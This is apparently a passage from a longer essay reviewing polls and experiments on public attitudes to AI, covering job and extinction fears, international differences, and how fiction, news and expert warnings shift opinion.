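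Public opinion of AI had mostly worsened before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about the same as in 2023. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was rising among young adults.

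Worry about jobs may be a large part of the explanation. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). That is only a correlation, and general pessimism could also make people expect job losses.

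The September warnings may still have increased the fear of extinction in particular. Repeating YouGov's old question would be the best way to find out.

### The fears that come first

Most Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about machines taking over. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News found that most people worried about both, but more people worried about misuse.

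Fears of a handover are also more common than fears of extinction. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, but only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov asked whom people trusted more to decide on the use of deadly force, 53% chose military leaders, 3% chose the military's AI systems, and 16% trusted both equally.

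These answers suggest that Americans' worries are closer to Forster's story than to *The Terminator*, though many Europeans would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm.

Job loss was the most common fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) in Anthropic's late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. The parties differ more about extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in the ABC poll saw as a high risk.

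Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction seldom treat it as urgent. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. They were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue.

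Some of them may have been expressing a general dislike of AI rather than making a forecast. Others may think extinction is far off, or that they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, was worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

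Still, people do care about policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. When Public First offered two options, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support for stopping altogether depends on the other options offered, but a preference for going more slowly appears in all three polls, which makes it one of the more reliable findings.

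Few people trust the companies to manage this themselves. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, and only 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing.

### Cures and easier days

People hope for roughly what Amodei and Altman promise, but with less confidence. In the 2025 poll for Yahoo, 60% thought AI would probably become advanced enough to help with problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, and 63% thought people would probably become unable to control it, so many must have expected both. CBS News also found that people hoped AI would lead to medical discoveries and make tasks easier.

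Far fewer people agree when pollsters ask about more than a possibility. In the ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive, and 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs.

People are more positive about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. The answers also depend on whether there is a middle option. ABC didn't offer one, and 57% said AI was bad for society. Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Many people who seem hostile to AI in a poll without a middle option would probably seem undecided in a poll with one.

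The public expects much less progress from AI than the people who build it do. Anthropic surveyed its staff and US adults in August and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Most people expect little change in how AI compares with professionals over the next ten years, according to YouGov's spring survey. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals, and 28% thought it would be better in ten years. For making complex ethical decisions, the figures were 10% and 13%.

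The public's forecast looks too low. Anthropic's employees have a financial interest in being right, and people who doubt the technology are less likely to work there. But the employees also see new models before anyone else, and they answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, though several of those results would have made a mathematician famous for life.

This gap makes the polls on extinction harder to interpret. The argument that AI could take over starts from the premise that machines will become far more capable than people. In the YouGov survey, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so eventually, but few expected it to overtake professionals in most kinds of work within a decade. Many people who say they fear extinction probably have different reasons from Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's. They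 may be thinking of a distant future, or of what other people could do with AI.

### Britain, Asia and Brazil

In *Scary Robots*, Cave and colleagues asked a representative sample of British adults about the four hopes and four fears they had found in fiction. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, produced more concern than excitement. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Many felt they had no influence over how AI developed, because companies or governments would decide or because technology would take its own course.

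That was before ChatGPT. After prominent researchers warned of extinction in 2023, the share of Britons who named AI among the top threats to human survival rose by ten points, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). In King's College London's more recent *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten Britons were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

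Fear is much less common in some other countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. About half of Americans and about half of Brazilians were more concerned, compared with only 16% of South Koreans, so the countries do not divide neatly into an anxious West and a hopeful East.

Trust in government may explain part of the difference, since people are presumably less afraid of a powerful machine if they think somebody competent is in charge of it. In the survey that Stanford HAI (2026) describes, an average of 54% of people across the countries surveyed trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of Americans said their government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and about half trusted neither party to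 handle it. But online surveys in Indonesia reach mostly city dwellers with more education than average, whose views may differ from those of farmers there.

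## Whether stories about AI change people's attitudes

The truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI was mainly worried about losing his job. The film may have made him more afraid of machines, or it may just have given him a way to talk about a fear he already had. Opinion polls cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Experiments sometimes can, but they have other problems.

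### Why it is hard to find out

If fans of films about murderous robots are unusually afraid of AI, the films may have frightened them, or people who already distrust machines may be more likely to choose such films. Fans may also differ from other people in age, sex and interest in technology, which can all affect attitudes to AI.

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people see or read. But it usually measures the effect of one film or a few pages on adults who, like those in the comparison group, have been hearing about evil computers since childhood. Such an experiment would not detect an effect that builds up over twenty years.

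Researchers could instead follow the same people for years, but real events would also affect those people's attitudes. Someone who turns against AI between two interviews may have watched *The Matrix* or lost a job to a chatbot.

### The Doomsday packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a text can change people's minds about AI, although its main question was whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. The researchers paid Americans to read several pages about AI and asked for their opinions before and after. One version of a packet about language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while another mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Other packets described recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films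 and products, in the same two ways.

The choice of words made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 opinions they measured and was unclear on the other.

Of the 815 people in the final sample, 97 had read a different packet, which the researchers called Doomsday. It contained extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading it, these people did become less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe.

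Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results would be ten times as likely if the packet had changed people's opinions as if it had not. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for AI's effect on society. (These numbers show how sure we can be that opinions changed, which is different from how much they changed.)

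The change in opinion about society is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for safety testing is less certain, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, and the second set may have invited gloomier answers. They also compared the Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, though comparing them with those of people who read the neutral packets would have been a better test. Readers who had just been paid to read several pages about catastrophe could probably guess what the researchers expected. The researchers also did not question these readers again a week later.

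It was unclear whether the packet made people more likely to believe that humans could lose control of AI, the opinion closest to the fear of a takeover. There may have been an effect that 97 readers were too few to reveal. The evidence favoured no change in opinions on whether AI would replace human workers. So a frightening text can apparently lower people's general opinion of AI without persuading them much of a particular danger.

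### Choosing between warnings

Campaigners want to know which warnings would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

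Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last of the six themes overall. Adults aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It also measured only which messages people preferred, so even the theme that came last might have moved people to write to their representatives. The most popular theme may not lead to action, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw jobs as a political matter.

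The wording of individual messages also mattered. One about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. Each theme had three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower the average for any theme.

The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which would normally be a reason to treat their findings with caution. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to find that people dislike hearing about it.

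Warnings have also had little measurable effect on experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, 87 of whom went on to the questions that followed a short reading. Each received one of four texts at random: a piece by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*; an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future; or an ordinary news article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, including one that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

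They became very slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. This is not good evidence that experts are harder to persuade than the public. Only about 22 people read each text, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and 77% of the sample already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

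Field suspects that many sceptical experts don't know the arguments. Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But this correlation was weak (−0.23), and it may arise because people who worry about a danger are more likely to read about it. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the readings might also have helped more, though a few minutes is little time to learn an unfamiliar argument.

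### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Many critics worry that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar concern. One thought that the vivid stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make the dangers of superintelligence easy to talk about, though these aren't necessarily the greatest risks.

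*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, and 1,500 were British. They saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that no group's headlines would be more sensational than another's.

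The doom headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Bad news about future AI may have made people more suspicious of AI today. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance.

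The second experiment found one sign of distraction. People who had read about doom thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The difference disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment, which had more participants. So they have good evidence that reading about doom does not, at least immediately, make people care much less about present harms.

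But people rating dangers on a scale don't have to choose between them. A reader can give both faked videos and killer machines nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee may have time for only one inquiry. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the dangers and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which would have come closer to testing how people choose, but their article reports only the ratings.

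The harder question is therefore about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

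*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what critics would need to show to establish that talk of existential risk is a distraction. Critics say, for instance, that such talk increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent. These may have happened for other reasons, and even if talk of doom caused them, they might not have distracted anyone. Investors hardly needed to hear about extinction to put money into a product as popular as ChatGPT. Executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction, but they could make the same case without mentioning extinction.

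Talk of existential risk reached the highest levels of government in 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety. No one knows what governments would otherwise have done with that time. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following year. Most of that law concerns present uses such as hiring and policing, though officials had begun drafting it before the warnings became prominent. Some measures, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, would help both people wrongly refused a loan and people worried about an AI takeover.

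### Menacing machines on the page and screen

Fiction presents a different problem because films don't usually state a conclusion about real technology. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tried to separate the effect of a message from the effect of film images. In March 2020 they gave a representative sample of 1,936 Americans a definition of AI. Some people also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read a "Pandora's box" message that it could "spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both messages or neither. People also saw pictures of Siri and Alexa, of two friendly robots, or of menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or saw no pictures.

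On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. People who read neither averaged 2.50, which was not statistically significantly different from either group. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more favourable about 55% of the time.

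The film images had no clear effect by themselves and seemed to matter only in combination with a message. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who had read the hopeful sentence and seen Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who had read the frightening sentence and seen the film villains. Comparing these two groups exaggerates the difference, because they had the highest and lowest averages of 16 groups of about 120 people each. In both groups, though, the sentence and the images matched in tone. Skynet's logo may mean little to someone without a sentence about the end of humanity to explain why it is there.

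Campaigners against autonomous weapons have also used film images. They call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of frightening people with science fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the website Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. Half the sample first said which science fiction films and series they had seen, and this reminder had no general effect either. Carpenter had found earlier that support for a campaign to ban such weapons did not depend on whether the question used the campaign's official name, which includes "killer robots".

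People who had seen a lot of science fiction, however, were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans dislike the weapons themselves, regardless of films. They are probably right about the label. But almost everyone has heard of the Terminator, so people may already imagine something like it when they hear "autonomous weapon", and adding two words to a question can't test for this.

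### A whole film, and six months of opinions

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people a complete film and followed up with them later, which few researchers do. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, a robot looks after an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory, and the two become friends. The other film was about a man who says he can travel in time, and had no robots.

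Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such a robot could do for an old person, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not detectably more willing to use one. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher, and the true effect could have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

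Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect of the film. It made the idea of a care robot clearer, students with a clearer idea thought such robots fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. Only the first step was tested by choosing the film at random. The others are correlations among the students' answers, and a student who already liked robots might have scored highly on every measure. Some students may also have liked the robot less even as they understood it better.

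The experiment does suggest that a film can teach people what a technology is for. Appel and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Other experiments have shown that people pick up facts from stories and use them to answer questions about the real world, though less readily when the story is a fantasy.

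Longer studies have had to rely on what people choose to watch. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 of the Americans from the 2020 experiment again about six months later. After adjusting for people's earlier opinions and for factors such as age and education, they found that those who watched a lot of science fiction had not become noticeably more or less favourable to AI than those who watched little.

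The results were different within smaller groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up more favourable to AI (2.89 on the same scale from 0 to 4) than people who rarely watched science fiction (2.30). But fans who often talked about technology ended up much less favourable (1.77) than fans who did not (2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that news reports made the friendly machines in films seem more realistic, while people talking about technology dwelt on the menacing ones because they are more fun to discuss.

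The result that this explanation accounts for may be a fluke. The researchers tested three combinations of watching, talking and following the news, which together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's opinions. They also didn't record what the fans talked about.

Results from other surveys are mixed. In some later American surveys, frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to support AI image generators and the uploading of human minds to computers, but also more likely to think that image generators would take artists' jobs. Together with Young and Carpenter's finding about weapons, these results suggest that fans are more interested in new technology without thinking it harmless, and may welcome some uses of it while opposing others.

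### An easier future to describe

Films might also influence which futures people can imagine, even if they don't believe what they see. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. They asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

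Students easily imagined bad futures, such as uprisings and dictatorships of machines. About a third of them at some point just named a film and assumed that the interviewer would understand. One student's entire first answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were either short and vague or much like the present, with additions such as robots that washed the dishes or houses that obeyed spoken commands. Very few students mentioned a film as a model for a good future, and one of those films was *Elysium*, in which the rich live on a space station above a ruined Earth.

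Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". Most students thought the films wildly exaggerated and expected nothing so extreme for a century or two, if ever, so the difference was not one of belief. Yet 50 of the 60 brought up science fiction without a prompt. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those had mentioned it anyway. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it, which shows how hard it would be to find a comparison group that such stories have not reached.

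The interviews show that students use films to describe bad futures, but not that films cause the gap. Good futures may just be harder to describe. Far more people can picture Dante's hell than his heaven, though he put equal effort into both. Sixty students in one city are also a narrow sample, though Vicsek and Pinter point out that the films the students mentioned are popular in much of the world.

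Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. The students interviewed later relied less on films and more on what they had seen AI do. Some thought using AI had shown how silly the films were, while others thought it made the films look more realistic. The two groups were different people, but it makes sense that films matter most to someone with no other source of information about AI.

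Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who cannot picture a good future with AI will not work for one. They recommend exercises in which citizens agree on a future they want and then work out how to reach it. They also suggest that people may dismiss real dangers because they sound like science fiction, a concern Trippenbach and colleagues share. The essay that dismissed the fear of a takeover as a film plot is an example. If people do react this way, *The Terminator* may have made some of them less worried about AI. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could easily do so by describing the same danger to two groups, mentioning the film to only one of them, and asking both how seriously they took it.

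### Use, trust and laws

Opinions given on a questionnaire matter most if they change what people do. There is little evidence about the use of digital tools beyond the answers of Appel's students, who said whether they would use a care robot that none of them could have bought. None of these studies recorded whether anyone used a chatbot more or less after a film or a warning.

How stories affect trust in particular AI tools is no better understood. Hou and colleagues mention two earlier experiments, in which describing AI products in human terms, or calling the AI in a car "trustworthy", made no overall difference to how people judged them. But those experiments varied a few words and did not use stories. The Doomsday readers lost confidence in safety testing, which is a kind of trust, but that does not mean they would stop using chatbots for everyday tasks.

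There is slightly more evidence about laws. Bingaman and colleagues asked, among other things, whether people supported public funding for AI research and whether they would ban AI altogether, so the small difference in responses to the hopeful and frightening sentences partly concerns policy. Young and Carpenter's result concerns a weapons ban that campaigners were actually seeking. But none of the researchers checked whether people wrote to a politician or voted differently, or whether a law changed.

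Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a case where fiction did affect policy. They think it worked because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas no one has lived through an AI takeover. Their explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a single case, and we can't know what policy would have been without the film.

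Experiments and surveys of the public would also miss an effect on the small number of people who build AI. Appel and colleagues mention studies of pioneers of flight who had read about journeys to the moon, and of virtual reality researchers who took questions from novels. Amodei wrote about Banks's Culture when he explained what a good future with AI might look like. A novel that influenced even one decision at a leading AI company could matter more than a small change of opinion among millions of viewers.

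### Fiction, news and warnings

The evidence does not support the common complaint that Hollywood has turned the public against AI. In a 2020 survey, Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI, and only 11% mentioned science fiction. Those who did were no more hostile to AI than other people. But films could have shaped nearly everyone's assumptions about AI, and comparing people who all grew up with those films would not reveal that influence. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen people to watch a series about AI for several months and ask others to watch something else.

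News seems to influence attitudes modestly, and the effect probably depends on its content. Americans who followed technology news almost every day in 2020 became more favourable to AI over the next six months than those who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 4. In a sample of 114 news stories from that period, 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a danger. Brewer and colleagues think people moved towards the message they heard more often, although people who choose to follow technology news probably like technology to begin with. If the news did change their attitudes, the grimmer headlines of 2026 should be making people less favourable to AI. Particular events may matter more than the general tone of the news. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Americans rarely searched for "AI regulation" until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared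 in August 2025, even though prominent researchers had warned of extinction in 2023.

Expert warnings have the clearest immediate effect, at least on people who read them, but the effect is much harder to find in the wider population. YouGov's polls found no lasting rise in the fear of extinction after three years of warnings. The effect on each reader may fade within days, or good experiences with AI may offset it. Most people also see only a headline, whereas Hou's readers were given several pages and a comprehension test. Asking those readers the same questions a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.
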